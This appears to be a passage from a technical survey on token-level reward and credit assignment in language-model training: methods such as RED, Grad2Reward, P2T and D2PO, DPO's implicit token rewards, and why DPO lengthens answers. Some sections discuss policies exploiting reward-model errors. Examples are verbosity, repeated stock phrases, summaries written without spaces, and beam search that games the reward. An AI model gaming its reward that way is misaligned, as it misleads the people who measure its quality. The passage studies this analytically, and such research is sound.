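η is 0.5 by default, and the sum runs over the tokens in the step. Every token gets the whole step score plus its share of a bonus. In a step of 100 tokens with a score of 1, the rewards add up to 100.5, so P2T replaces the objective rather than redistributing the score. Because P2T uses absolute values, a token that lowered the score in a positive-scoring step gets as large a bonus as one that raised it by the same amount.

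Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, divide the verdict of a judge. The judge is a frozen copy of the starting policy that answers "True" or "False" to whether a response meets a criterion, such as advising the user to see a doctor. The method takes the gradient of the log-probability of that verdict *z* under criterion *c*, multiplies it by each token's embedding, and turns the results into shares:

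$$b_t=\nabla_{e_t}\log p(z\mid x,y,c)^{\top}e_t,\qquad r_t=\frac{e^{b_t/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{b_k/\tau}}\,r(x,y)$$

The estimate *b*ₜ has the same form as P2T's, with zeros as the null embedding. The temperature τ controls how unequal the shares are. The shares add up to 1, so the token rewards add up to the response's reward. But the exponential makes every share positive, so even a token that counted against the verdict gets some of the reward.

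When the reward is positive, Grad2Reward has the same bias towards longer text as Attention Based Credit, because its shares depend on the whole response and training uses returns. It also subtracts one average from the returns at all positions. If two four-token answers each have a reward of 1 split evenly across their tokens, the returns for each answer are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The average is 0.625, so the last two tokens of both answers get negative advantages. Ordinary GRPO would give every token an advantage of zero, because the answers are equally good. The common average mostly adds noise, which shrinks over many samples, but the difference in return between stopping and continuing remains.

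### What the training runs measured

All four methods raised the measures that their developers chose, but none of the developers reported how long the responses became.

| Method | Sum of token rewards | Quality measure outside the training reward | Length or repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Based Credit | the response score | a language model's choice between answers | neither |
| RED | the score minus a constant for the prompt | GPT-4 and 20 human raters | a diversity score |
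| Grad2Reward | the response's reward | two other models as graders | neither |
| P2T | grows with the length of each step | share of correct answers | neither |

Chan and colleagues compared their method with ordinary PPO on three tasks. Their method's average reward during training was 8.32 against PPO's 7.21 for writing positive film reviews, 9.18 against 9.03 for summaries and 6.55 against 5.78 for answering questions. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model chooses between two answers, the judge preferred the new method's answers 69% of the time. They varied length only by forcing the film reviews into set ranges of up to 140–160 tokens. Training on long reviews became unstable with one score at the end but stayed stable with token rewards, which also led to higher reward on long reviews than on short ones. Longer reviews could therefore earn more reward, but the policy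 did not control their length.

The evidence in *RED* is broader and more mixed. On Nectar, a dataset of chat prompts, a LLaMA model's average reward rose from 1.46 with ordinary PPO to 3.48 with RED. GPT-4 preferred RED's answers 33% of the time and PPO's 19.5% of the time, and called the rest ties. Human raters, who could pick more than one of three answers, chose RED's 42% of the time and PPO's 23.5%. With the newer LLaMA3, the reward again rose sharply, from 3.97 to 5.63, but the margin over the starting model in GPT-4's comparisons barely changed. It was 12.5 points for PPO (38% wins, 25.5% losses) and 13 points for RED (44.5% wins, 31.5% losses). GPT-4 still favoured RED over PPO in a direct comparison, by 41% to 29%. Both methods produced text of about the same diversity, which is evidence against gross repetition.

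Attention Based Credit did worse than ordinary PPO in the same experiments, with a reward of −0.43 on Nectar against PPO's 1.46. Chan and colleagues had found that it did better than PPO on their own tasks, so whether it helps seems to depend on the models and data.

Zhang and colleagues tested their policies with stronger graders than the one used in training. A small Qwen model trained with Grad2Reward scored 44.5 on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, compared with 39.5 when trained with GRPO. With a second grader, the scores were 36.4 and 32.4. However, these graders used the same kind of criteria as the training judge. In the paper's case study, a question about malaria drugs, the Grad2Reward answer is nearly twice as long as the baseline's. One example is weak evidence of a trend, but grading by checklist tends to favour answers that cover more, so a length comparison would have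 helped.

Wu and colleagues measured the share of maths problems solved, which flattering text cannot easily raise. Across seven benchmarks, a Qwen model with seven billion parameters averaged 48.0% with GRPO, 50.6% when every token also got its step's score, and 53.8% with P2T. Accuracy therefore did not fall as the reward rose, though solutions could still have grown longer.

### Scores before the response ends

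RED relies on outputs that the reward model's training loss does not evaluate. Huang and colleagues found that outputs before the end marker were almost always negative for every policy and reward model they used. Nothing in the training loss prevents these negative outputs, as the theorem from Rashid and colleagues implies. When a response lacks an end marker, Huang and colleagues replace its score with −1.

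RED gives most of the credit to the ending when a run of negative outputs is followed by a normal final score. If the output is −5 just before the end marker and the final score is 3, the end marker gets 8, more than the response's entire score. In the summary above, the jump came slightly earlier. The output was −4.87 after the first token and −4.63 after "leave", so the tokens after the first, through "leave", contributed +0.24. The last four tokens contributed +5.28, mostly from "alone" and the question mark. The end marker itself added only 0.41, perhaps because the closing question mark already made the text look finished.

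The low outputs are a potential, so they leave the best policy unchanged, but they can still distort PPO's advantage estimates while the value function is learning. *RED* uses the same factor of 0.95 per token as in the theory section. If the output stays at −5 for another 10 tokens, the estimated advantage of continuing falls by 2.0, and over 50 tokens it falls by 4.6. RED could therefore favour shorter responses early in training, while splitting a positive score across tokens by attention favours longer ones. Both predictions come from calculations, and the first assumes that RED's reward models behave like those of Huang and colleagues. *RED* does not report whether they do.

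Rashid and colleagues propose training on prefixes, which ties the partial scores to a chance of winning. RED's reward for a token would then be the change in the log-odds of beating a fixed rival. A token that raised the chance of winning from 50% to 73% would receive 1.0 wherever it appeared, and a predictable end marker would receive almost nothing.

They tested prefix training for guiding a frozen language model, not for training a policy. At each position, the reward model scored ten candidate tokens, and those scores shifted the tokens' probabilities. A separate reward model judged the Reddit summaries. With greedy token selection, guidance from a model trained on full responses scored 1.57 and guidance from a prefix-trained model scored 2.06, compared with −0.11 for unguided sampling. So an ordinary reward model's scores on partial text were useful here, even though the loss doesn't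 require them to be. In English-to-German translation, the score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, was 31.7 without guidance, 29.4 with the ordinary model and 33.2 with the prefix-trained model. Those differences are smaller than the reported margins of error.

### Attribution and causal credit

An attention weight shows how much the model draws on a position, not how much the score would change without that token. The information at that position may matter little to the score, or it may come from other tokens, since by the last layer each position already mixes in the text before it. *RED* attributes Attention Based Credit's poor results to this mismatch. Chan and colleagues reply that attention still shows which tokens the reward model focuses on, and their film-review results support this, with attention shares scoring 8.32 and an even split 6.60. On question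 answering, however, the even split achieved most of the improvement without identifying which tokens mattered. It scored 6.44, compared with 5.78 for one score at the end and 6.55 for attention.

*RED* defends its token rewards partly with a survey. Twenty people each looked at ten responses with their token rewards, and judged 97% of the sets reasonable. They considered only the most important words and did not compare RED's rewards with shuffled ones or with another method's, so the result is weak evidence of accuracy. In another test, *RED* added random noise to the token rewards, as large as their own variation within the response, and corrected the last token to keep the total the same. Training with these noisy rewards still beat ordinary PPO. The paper presents this as a strength, which it is for a developer, but it also means that better training results are poor evidence that the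 token rewards are correct.

A similar result appears when the total changes only by a constant. One variant of RED spread the reward model's output for the prompt evenly over the response to match the original total exactly, which in theory should make no difference. Average reward was nearly identical on the training prompts, at 3.34 and 3.35, but on test prompts it was 2.77 for the variant and 3.48 for RED. Because equivalent objectives can produce results this different, it is risky to attribute a method's success to how accurately it divides the reward among tokens.

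Gradient methods answer the objection better because they estimate the effect of removing a token. Ablations by Zhang and colleagues also suggest that how credit is divided among tokens matters. When they used only the size of the gradient, the HealthBench score fell from 44.5 to about 38. Compared with the GRPO scores in their main results, the cruder versions are ahead on two benchmarks and behind on two, so dividing credit badly can be worse than not dividing it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the cruder versions beat GRPO on every benchmark, but the GRPO row in that comparison repeats the untrained model's scores.

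The estimates rest on an approximation that holds for small changes, but replacing a whole token is a large change. Accuracy also depends on what replaces the token. Wu and colleagues got 53.8% with a padding token, 51.4% with an embedding of zeros and 50.3% with the end marker, which was slightly worse than giving every token the plain step score. They suggest that the end marker carries its own signal because it marks a response as complete, and the reward model learned to judge complete responses. If the estimates were accurate, keeping the sign of each token's influence should have improved the credit, but it lowered accuracy to 52.6%. Wu and colleagues suspect an imbalance between positive and negative terms within a step. Unreliable signs could also explain the drop.

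Even an exact replacement would measure something different from what training needs. Suppose a solution copies a 6 from the problem as a 9 and then calculates correctly with the 9. Blanking out the first 9 leaves every later line in place, including the wrong answer. The causal test described in the first section replaces the 9 and lets the policy continue, so the later lines can change too. None of the four methods' developers report a comparison with that test. An accurate attribution would also reproduce the reward model's mistakes. If the model overrates confident phrases, those phrases cause the high score, so an accurate attribution would credit them however little they help the reader.

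### From token scores to exploitation

Inspecting token scores can reveal an incentive, such as a large reward for the ending, but not how a policy will respond to it. Training can also lead the policy to produce text that nobody thought to inspect. Huang and colleagues found summaries with no spaces between words in two runs, and a test set of ordinary responses would be unlikely to include such text.

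Chan and colleagues warn that a method that optimizes the reward model more effectively may also exploit its errors more effectively. They saw no sign of this compared with ordinary PPO, but say they did not explore it fully. In the LLaMA3 results for RED, the reward rose much more than the margin over the starting model. This is consistent with their concern but doesn't establish it, because the direct comparison still favoured RED.

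Chan and colleagues and the *RED* experiments both compared runs that used the same reward model, one with a single score at the end and one with the score divided among the tokens. That setup provides most of what is needed to test for exploitation. Counting the tokens in the responses would have been enough to test the predictions about length.

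## Inspection and controlled tests: DPO's token rewards by position and wording

Anyone who has a DPO-trained model and its reference model can compute DPO's token rewards, the scaled log-ratios described earlier, for any text. In theory, these rewards divide the response score sensibly if the trained model is optimal for the preferences behind its data. Real models only approximate that condition, so researchers have checked which tokens get large rewards and whether those rewards persist when the wording changes.

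### Altered words in three summaries

The best-known evidence that DPO's token rewards assign credit meaningfully comes from *From r to Q*. The paper trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, with DPO on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. It then added errors to a correct summary and coloured every token of both versions by its DPO reward. In one post, the writer had asked for a salary of $38,000 to $45,000 and received an offer of $38,000 for an entry-level job. The altered summary gives the offer as "250k" and the job as a "management position". Both errors stood out in the colouring, while the rewards of the other tokens changed little.

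The second error, "management", is more informative because it comes after the summary has already got the salary wrong. The tokens between the two errors kept ordinary values, so the model was not simply lowering the reward of everything after the first mistake. The other two examples gave similar results, with a "busted knee" in a post about shin splints and an "iPhone" in a post about choosing a video camera. In all three pairs, the correct summary also had the higher total reward.

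This evidence comes from only three posts with errors inserted by hand, and the token rewards are shown as colours, without statistics. *From r to Q* describes the observations as qualitative and calls for a larger study. Inserted errors are also unexpected text, for which log-ratios can be large even when the two models' probabilities barely differ. If the reference model gives a word a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the trained model 1 in 30,000, the log-ratio is −1.1, the same as for a drop from 60% to 20%. A useful control would have been to insert wording that was equally unexpected but true.

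### Large rewards at the start

*Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu et al., 2025) and *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) measured how DPO's effect varies with position. The first studied a Llama 3 model, and the second studied models from the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral-NeMo families. Both papers computed the KL divergence at each position between the next-token probabilities of the DPO model and those of the model it started from. In every case the divergence was largest near the beginning of the response and shrank as the response went on.

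This divergence is DPO's token reward in another form. When the trained model picks the next token after a text *s*, the average reward for that token is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right]=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

In text that the trained model generates, early tokens get the largest rewards on average. This isn't a fixed bonus for position, because the average also depends on which model generates the token. *From r to Q* shows that when the reference model generates it, the average reward is minus β times the divergence in the other direction, which is never positive. Where the two models differ most, individual rewards can be large and positive or large and negative.

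Shao and colleagues suggest that training has less to change late in a response because the earlier text largely determines what comes next. In 1,000 sampled responses, the probability the model assigned to its tokens rose with position, reaching about 0.9.

### Whether the opening settles the preference

The early weight would be an artifact if openings had little to do with which response people prefer. Qi and colleagues tested this by cutting off the ends of both responses in every training pair. They illustrate the idea with the question of whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, where the first sentence of each answer already shows which one is right. They trained ordinary reward models, with a separate output layer, on the shortened pairs and measured accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with a known better answer:

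| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |

Training on only the first half of each response matched or nearly matched training on the full response, and did better on one dataset. These models do not use log-ratios, so DPO cannot be the source of the pattern. DPO training gave a similar result. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 21.5% before training, 24.9% after training on full responses, 25.2% on first halves and 21.1% on first quarters.

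Keeping only the first 40% of each Skywork response raised accuracy on reasoning questions from 70.4% to 81.0%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary chat from 80.7% to 70.4%, a loss that the overall scores don't show. The ends of those responses therefore did contain useful information. Cutting both responses in a pair by the same proportion also leaves the longer one longer, so a reward model can still learn to use length if length helps predict the preference.

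Late tokens also add information to DPO's own rewards. Qi and colleagues summed the implicit reward over a growing share of each response and compared the sum with the recorded preference. Agreement was already substantial for the opening alone, but it kept improving as they included more of the response.

An opening can also predict quality without causing it, because a writer who starts well usually continues well. Another experiment tested causation more directly by having the DPO model write the first tokens of each response and the reference model write the rest. A separate reward model scored these responses higher than ones produced by blending the two models' probabilities at every token, at the same divergence from the reference model. Changing only the opening therefore improved the outcome, even though a different model finished the text. The experiment doesn't show that the rest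 of the response is unimportant, and quality was itself measured by a reward model.

Much of the early weight therefore looks like correct credit. A token's share should reflect how much it changes the expected outcome, and most of that change happens in the first sentence when it commits the response to a right or wrong answer. This is why the answer "Marie Curie" in the earlier radium example received almost half its credit on the first name. Qi and colleagues, however, warn that a model that learns mainly from the openings of responses may improve on benchmarks while moving further from what people value in a full response.

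### Giving early tokens extra weight

Shao and colleagues take the pattern as a reason to strengthen it. Their method, D2PO, multiplies each token's reward by a factor that shrinks with its position, so that a response's score becomes:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The best value of γ was 0.98, at which a token's weight falls to half after about 35 tokens, 13% after 100 and less than 2% after 200. The weighted sum can rank two responses differently from the plain sum, so D2PO replaces DPO's objective.

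A Gemma 2 model with nine billion parameters, trained with D2PO on pairs of its own responses, won 59.7% of length-adjusted comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 53.4% with DPO. On Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark with harder prompts, it won 66.4% against 56.7%. Human evaluators compared 200 pairs of answers to AlpacaEval prompts and chose D2PO's answer 116 times and DPO's 48 times. When γ was slightly above 1, which gives later tokens more weight, the model did worse than with ordinary DPO on both benchmarks.

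These gains don't establish that early tokens carry more of the preference. The paper derives an upper limit on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one. One term in the limit grows when γ is small, because training then ignores later rewards, and another grows when γ is close to 1, because policy errors add up over more tokens. The derivation assumes only that the rewards have a maximum size, so it would justify some decay even if every token mattered equally. D2PO's answers were also shorter than DPO's, which may account for part of the human preference.

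Two other ways of favouring the opening helped much less. Dropping the last part of each response reached 54.7% on AlpacaEval 2, and using weights that decrease linearly reached 54.5%. Shao and colleagues describe both methods as worse than ordinary DPO, but in their main results DPO scores slightly below both methods on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, and above them only on a third benchmark. A third alternative, which divides each token's reward by a power of its position, came close to D2PO on AlpacaEval 2 (57.7% against 59.7%) and beat it on Arena-Hard (71.2% against 66.4%), though its answers were longer. The benefit therefore depends on how the weights decrease across the response, not just on whether early tokens get more weight.

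### Rewards that move during training

A large token reward is not necessarily reliable. *Se-DPO* trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 2,000 preference pairs using DPO, and computed token rewards on the same 200 samples at 15 checkpoints. The partial overlap noted earlier, between the top fifth of tokens early in training and the top fifth at the end, was 56%, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Token credit read from a half-trained model can therefore differ from credit read at the end of training.

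Rewards were also less stable where the reference model was uncertain about the next token. Entropy measures this uncertainty and is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Across positions, entropy had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the variation in a token's reward between checkpoints in the second half of training. This is partly because the same change in probability has a larger effect on the log-ratio when the probability is low. A rise from 2% to 4% adds 0.69, but a rise from 80% to 82% adds only 0.02. The correlation was weaker where rewards were larger.

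If text becomes more predictable as it goes on, the opening has some of the highest entropy in the response, and its rewards are probably among both the largest and the least stable. This is an inference from separate experiments on different models, but it is a reason to be cautious about ranking tokens within an opening.

A stable token reward can still be wrong. *Se-DPO* measures noise as variation between checkpoints, so this measure would miss a token that had the same wrong reward at every checkpoint. The paper notes that earlier work found large implicit rewards on punctuation and line breaks, and suggests that such patterns belong to an early stage of training, because the ranking of tokens gradually settles. The evidence for this is thin, because the paper measures settling by similarity to the final checkpoint, which has to reach 1 when that checkpoint is compared with itself. Nobody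 checked whether the tokens ranked highest at the end were the ones that mattered to the preference. Line breaks aren't always filler, though. In the poems that the team examined, they sometimes got high credit because they were part of the structure.

*Se-DPO* uses the two signals to reweight DPO's token rewards as training proceeds. The ideal weight in its formula is the size of a token's true reward divided by the variance of its noise, and a small network learns to approximate this from the current reward and the reference model's entropy. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 47.4%, against 38.2% for DPO. But on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations graded out of ten, the model averaged 6.9 against DPO's 8.2. To show that the weights must keep changing, the paper compares them with weights frozen after roughly the first 4% of training. The frozen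 weights did worse, which is unsurprising because the log-ratios had barely moved from zero by then. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about weights frozen later.

Other methods depend on the sign of a token's reward as well as its size. *TLRS-DPO* (Ji and Wan, 2026) treats tokens with high log-ratios in a rejected response as risky and adds a penalty for those with the highest. In the radium example, the wrong answer "Marie Newton" has a positive reward on "Marie" and a negative one on "Newton", so the method would give "Marie" the higher risk score, although "Newton" is the mistake. The paper still reports a relative improvement of 10.6% over DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2. As with the noisy token rewards in the *RED* experiments, better training results are weak evidence that the method credits the right tokens.

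### Explicit and implicit reward models

The most controlled tests concern wording. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of scoring a response with the same language model. An explicit reward model, the ordinary kind, has an extra output layer that computes a score from the network's internal representation of the full response. An implicit reward model uses DPO's summed log-ratios as the score. Both can be trained on the same pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss, but several earlier studies had found that implicit models rank new responses less accurately.

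Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model can learn to recognize good answers without learning to write them. This refutes one proposed explanation, that implicit models are harder to train because their score is a probability ratio, which seems to require learning both. The score depends on how much a probability has changed, and a correct answer can become 100,000 times more probable and still never appear in practice if its probability started at 1 in 10³⁰. The researchers confirmed this with the puzzle of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit models ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, against 98.0% for the explicit models, but did not produce a single correct route.

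Their own explanation comes from following one training step. Suppose the model trains on a prompt *x* with preferred response *y*⁺ and rejected response *y*⁻, and we ask how the score of some other response *ȳ* to a prompt *x̄* changes. To keep the algebra manageable, they hold the internal representations *h* fixed and let only the final layer learn. For an explicit model, the change is proportional to

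$$\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\;h_{x,y^+}-h_{x,y^-}\big\rangle$$

A new response's score rises if its representation is closer to the preferred response's than to the rejected one's. Wording affects the score only through the representation. Because representations tend to capture meaning, a paraphrase of the preferred response can score higher after the training step even if the two share no words.

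For an implicit model, the change is a sum over all pairings of a token in the new response with a token in a training response. Each pairing contributes the similarity of the two contexts multiplied by a coefficient. For token *k* of the new response and token *l* of a training response *v*, the coefficient is:

$$\rho_{k,l}=\mathbf{1}[\bar y_k=v_l]-\pi(\bar y_k\mid x,v_{<l})-\pi(v_l\mid \bar x,\bar y_{<k})+\sum_a \pi(a\mid \bar x,\bar y_{<k})\,\pi(a\mid x,v_{<l})$$

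The first term is 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. The next two are the probabilities the model gives each token in the other's position, and the last measures how much the model's predictions at the two positions overlap. Pairings with the preferred response add to the score, and pairings with the rejected response subtract from it.

In an invented example, the preferred response contains "yes", and in both contexts the model gives "yes" a probability of 50%, "sure" 40% and "certainly" 10%. The coefficient then depends on which word the new response uses:

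| Word in the new response | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| yes | +0.42 |
| sure | −0.48 |
| certainly | −0.18 |
| penguin | −0.08 |

If the contexts are similar, training on "yes" raises the score of "yes" and lowers the score of "sure" by more than that of an irrelevant word. This happens because probabilities must add up to 1, so when one word becomes more likely, its alternatives become less likely, and the most likely alternatives are often synonyms. Training against a word in the rejected response has the opposite effect and can raise the score of another word with the same bad meaning.

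### Unseen words

Razin and colleagues prove this for the simplest case, in which every response is a single token. They again hold the representations fixed and assume both kinds of model can rank all the training pairs correctly. The implicit model then has an accuracy of exactly 0.5 on pairs of tokens that never appeared as responses in training, however long it trains and however good its representations are.

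The proof depends on the final layer, which has a separate row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. When the loss compares two single-token responses to one prompt, everything cancels except the rows for those two tokens, so training changes no other rows. If the model trains on "yes" and "no", the rows for "certainly" and "nope" stay the same. Those two words therefore have equal implicit rewards, and the tie counts as half a correct answer. An explicit model instead uses one set of weights for all responses. After enough training, it correctly ranks any new pair that the widest-margin boundary between the preferred and rejected training responses would rank correctly.

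Real responses are longer and real training changes the representations, so the team ran a small experiment without those restrictions. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Four handwritten replies expressed agreement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and these were always the preferred ones. Four others expressed disagreement, such as "My judgement: no". Explicit and implicit versions of four small language models trained on 80 prompts, and the team then tested them on the original replies and on paraphrases:

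| Replies | Prompts | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | training and new | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased | training | 1.00 | 0.022 |
| Paraphrased | new | 1.00 | 0.019 |

On new wording, the implicit models reversed the preference almost every time. The theorem for single tokens does not predict this reversal, but the coefficients above allow it. Changing the learning rate or β made little difference.

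A shared opening word may explain part of the reversal more simply than competition between synonyms. Both paraphrases that express agreement begin with "My response would be". Two of the original rejected replies begin with "My judgement", and none of the preferred ones begins with "My". Training against "My" as an opening word would lower the score of the agreeing paraphrases whatever came next, though this would still be dependence on wording. There were only two paraphrases of each kind, so the 120 prompts and four models repeat a handful of comparisons. The experiment shows convincingly that a reversal can happen, but not how often it would happen with varied text.

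### Tests on chat and maths

For a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues trained six models with one to eight billion parameters on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat. GPT-4.1 then reworded the test responses or translated them into French and Spanish. In a check of 40 paraphrases by hand, 39 kept the original meaning. The team also tested the models on maths and code, which differ from the training data in subject:

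| Test set | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original wording | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardBench maths | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

Explicit models outperformed implicit models on every version of the chat data, but implicit models matched or outperformed them on maths and code. Dependence on wording therefore doesn't fully explain the results, and Razin and colleagues leave open why implicit models do better when the subject changes.

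The chat results also show the effect of wording less clearly than the handwritten replies did. Paraphrasing lowered the explicit models' accuracy by 6.5 points and the implicit models' by 6.7, so the gap between them hardly changed. Because the implicit models started closer to the 50% expected from guessing, they lost nearly half of their margin above that level, while the explicit models lost only a quarter of theirs. But translation into French lowered the explicit models' accuracy more, by 10.7 points compared with 3.0 for the implicit models. Razin and colleagues attribute even the gap on the original test set to wording, because new responses with familiar content use different words from those in training. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

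After training on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, the explicit and implicit models both ranked about 97% of held-out pairs from the same dataset correctly. On RewardBench's maths questions, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit models 51.5%. The team treats the switch between datasets as a change of wording within one subject, but the two were built separately and may differ in other ways. The implicit models scored 73.7% on the same RewardBench questions after training on chat, so they seem to have learned something specific to RewardMATH that didn't help on RewardBench.

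Further tests ruled out two possible causes of the weakness on reworded text: reading unfinished responses and dividing by the reference model's probabilities. A variant of the explicit model that averaged the representations at every token of the response, instead of using only the last, behaved like the standard version. So did a variant of the implicit model that left out the reference model.

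The size of the training set may matter more. The models made five passes over at most a few thousand pairs, and by the end they ranked more than 99% of them correctly. Developers often use far more data and fewer passes. The main runs in the *Se-DPO* experiments, for example, used about 60,000 pairs once each. More varied phrasing might weaken the link between a preference and particular words, because the preferred responses would contain more synonyms.

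All of these accuracies concern whole responses. DPO's token rewards add up to the implicit score, so a reversed ranking means that some of them are misplaced, but it doesn't identify which. A ranking error also doesn't determine what a policy would do. In DPO, the policy and the implicit reward model are the same network, so a higher reward for "yes" simply makes the model write "yes" more often and "sure" less often, which is harmless if the two are equally good. The model would be exploiting the reward if, for example, it collected more by repeating stock phrases from the preferred responses while its answers got no better. Razin and colleagues did not train a policy on implicit rewards, but they found that implicit models gave two responses closer scores, which, according to their earlier work, slows reinforcement learning. A policy trained on such rewards might therefore be slower both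 to improve and to find the favoured words.

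## Length when DPO's token rewards are added up

DPO scores a response by adding up its token rewards, so the score depends on the number of tokens as well as the size of each reward. This favours longer responses only when the average reward is positive. If the rewards average 0.01 per token, a 100-token answer scores 1 and a 300-token answer scores 3. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the longer answer an 88% chance of being preferred, although its tokens are no better on average. If the rewards average −0.01, the scores are −1 and −3, and the longer answer's chance drops to 12%.

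At DPO's optimum, the token rewards add up to the response's score minus a constant for the prompt, so adding words changes the sum only if it changes the score. Real models fall short of that optimum, and in 2024 several teams found that DPO could make answers much longer, though they disagreed about the cause.

### How length enters the loss

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, blame the sum itself. For a preferred response *y*ʷ with *T*_w tokens and a rejected response *y*ˡ with *T*_l tokens, DPO's loss is −log σ(Δ), where Δ is the gap between the two sums:

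$$\Delta=\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T_w}\log\frac{\pi(y^w_t\mid x,y^w_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w_t\mid x,y^w_{<t})}-\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T_l}\log\frac{\pi(y^l_t\mid x,y^l_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l_t\mid x,y^l_{<t})}$$

The gradient, which sets the direction and size of each update, contains two sums of the same lengths:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T_w}\nabla\log\pi(y^w_t\mid x,y^w_{<t})-\sum_{t=1}^{T_l}\nabla\log\pi(y^l_t\mid x,y^l_{<t})\right]$$

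Length affects both the bracket and the factor σ(−Δ), which is the pair's weight. The bracket has one term per token, so a pair with a 300-token preferred answer and a 100-token rejected one contributes 300 terms that raise probabilities and 100 that lower them. Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so Δ is 0 and every pair has a weight of 0.5. If the token rewards in both answers later average +0.01, Δ is 2 and the weight falls to 0.12. With the lengths swapped, Δ is −2 and the weight rises to 0.88.

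Lu and colleagues argue that DPO overestimates the reward of long preferred answers, so these pairs contribute more to the updates and the model learns to be verbose. Their argument holds for the bracketed term in DPO's gradient but not for the weight that multiplies it. An overestimated reward gap makes the pair look already learned, which reduces the weight. The two effects oppose each other, so the formula alone doesn't show that DPO lengthens answers.

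### Training data and the model's own answers

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) was the first detailed study of the problem. DPO was then the usual choice for open models, and nine of the top ten on one public leaderboard used it. The researchers trained Pythia 2.8B on two sets of human preferences, one for dialogues from the AI company Anthropic and one for Reddit summaries. Preferred responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones, at 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for the dialogues and 37.9 against 35.2 for the summaries. Yet the DPO models wrote answers about twice as long, far outside the usual range of the data. Answers were longest with small values of β, which let the policy move further from the reference model.

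On the dialogues, answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The model's win rate against the dataset's preferred answers, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point. Length kept growing over the rest of the two training passes, but the win rate did not improve. Because GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, Park and colleagues suspect that even the early gain came partly from length.

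Park and colleagues then computed the implicit reward on the dataset's own responses, where it had little or no correlation with length, and on answers written by the trained model, where length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in reward. They conclude that the implicit reward fails on text unlike its training data, as explicit reward models often do.

Part of this contrast may have a simpler explanation. As noted earlier, token rewards are never negative on average when the trained model writes the text, so each extra token tends to raise the sum. Any model that keeps differing from its reference model late in a response could therefore show some correlation with length on its own answers, whether or not it had learned to value length. Park and colleagues found the correlation even in models trained with a length penalty, which fits this explanation. A model trained with randomly assigned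 preferences would be a useful control, since it would also move away from the reference model. On the dataset's responses, the average token reward is lower. *From r to Q* reports that the rewards of both preferred and rejected responses fall during DPO if the model first trains on the preferred ones, as is common.

### Wider beam search

Beam search is a way to optimize more strongly for DPO's reward without more training. It keeps several of the most probable partial responses, called beams, and extends them all instead of committing to one token at a time. *From r to Q* shows that, for an optimal DPO model, searching for the most probable response is equivalent to searching for the highest reward once the reference model's log-probabilities are included.

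*From r to Q* tested beam search on summaries of 256 Reddit posts, using three DPO models. Five beams raised the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries by 10–15% over a single beam. With more than five, summaries became much longer and win rates fell, even though the GPT-4 judge tends to favor longer summaries. The paper describes this as a sign that the search was exploiting errors in the reward.

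The growing sum of rewards does not directly explain the lengthening here, because beam search adds up log-probabilities. These are never positive, so each extra token lowers a response's total, and a plain search should favour short text. Many implementations divide the total by length, which weakens this preference, and repetitive text lowers the total only slightly because each repeated token is almost certain. Running the same search on the reference model would have shown how much of the lengthening came from DPO.

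### Raters, sums and unfamiliar text

Three explanations are therefore possible: people prefer longer answers, the summed reward grows with the number of tokens, or the reward is inaccurate on text unlike its training data. The first is possible even though the length gap in the preference data is small, because DPO can amplify a weak preference. At the optimum, a response's probability is its reference probability multiplied by a factor proportional to *e*^(*r*/β), where *r* is the reward. Suppose raters value each extra token at only 0.001. An answer with 100 extra tokens then wins just 52.5% of comparisons. But with β at 0.05, its probability relative to the shorter answer grows by a factor of *e*², or 7.4. With β at 0.5, the factor is only 1.2. A DPO model that accurately learns the raters' preferences could therefore write much longer answers than those in its data, especially when β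 is small.

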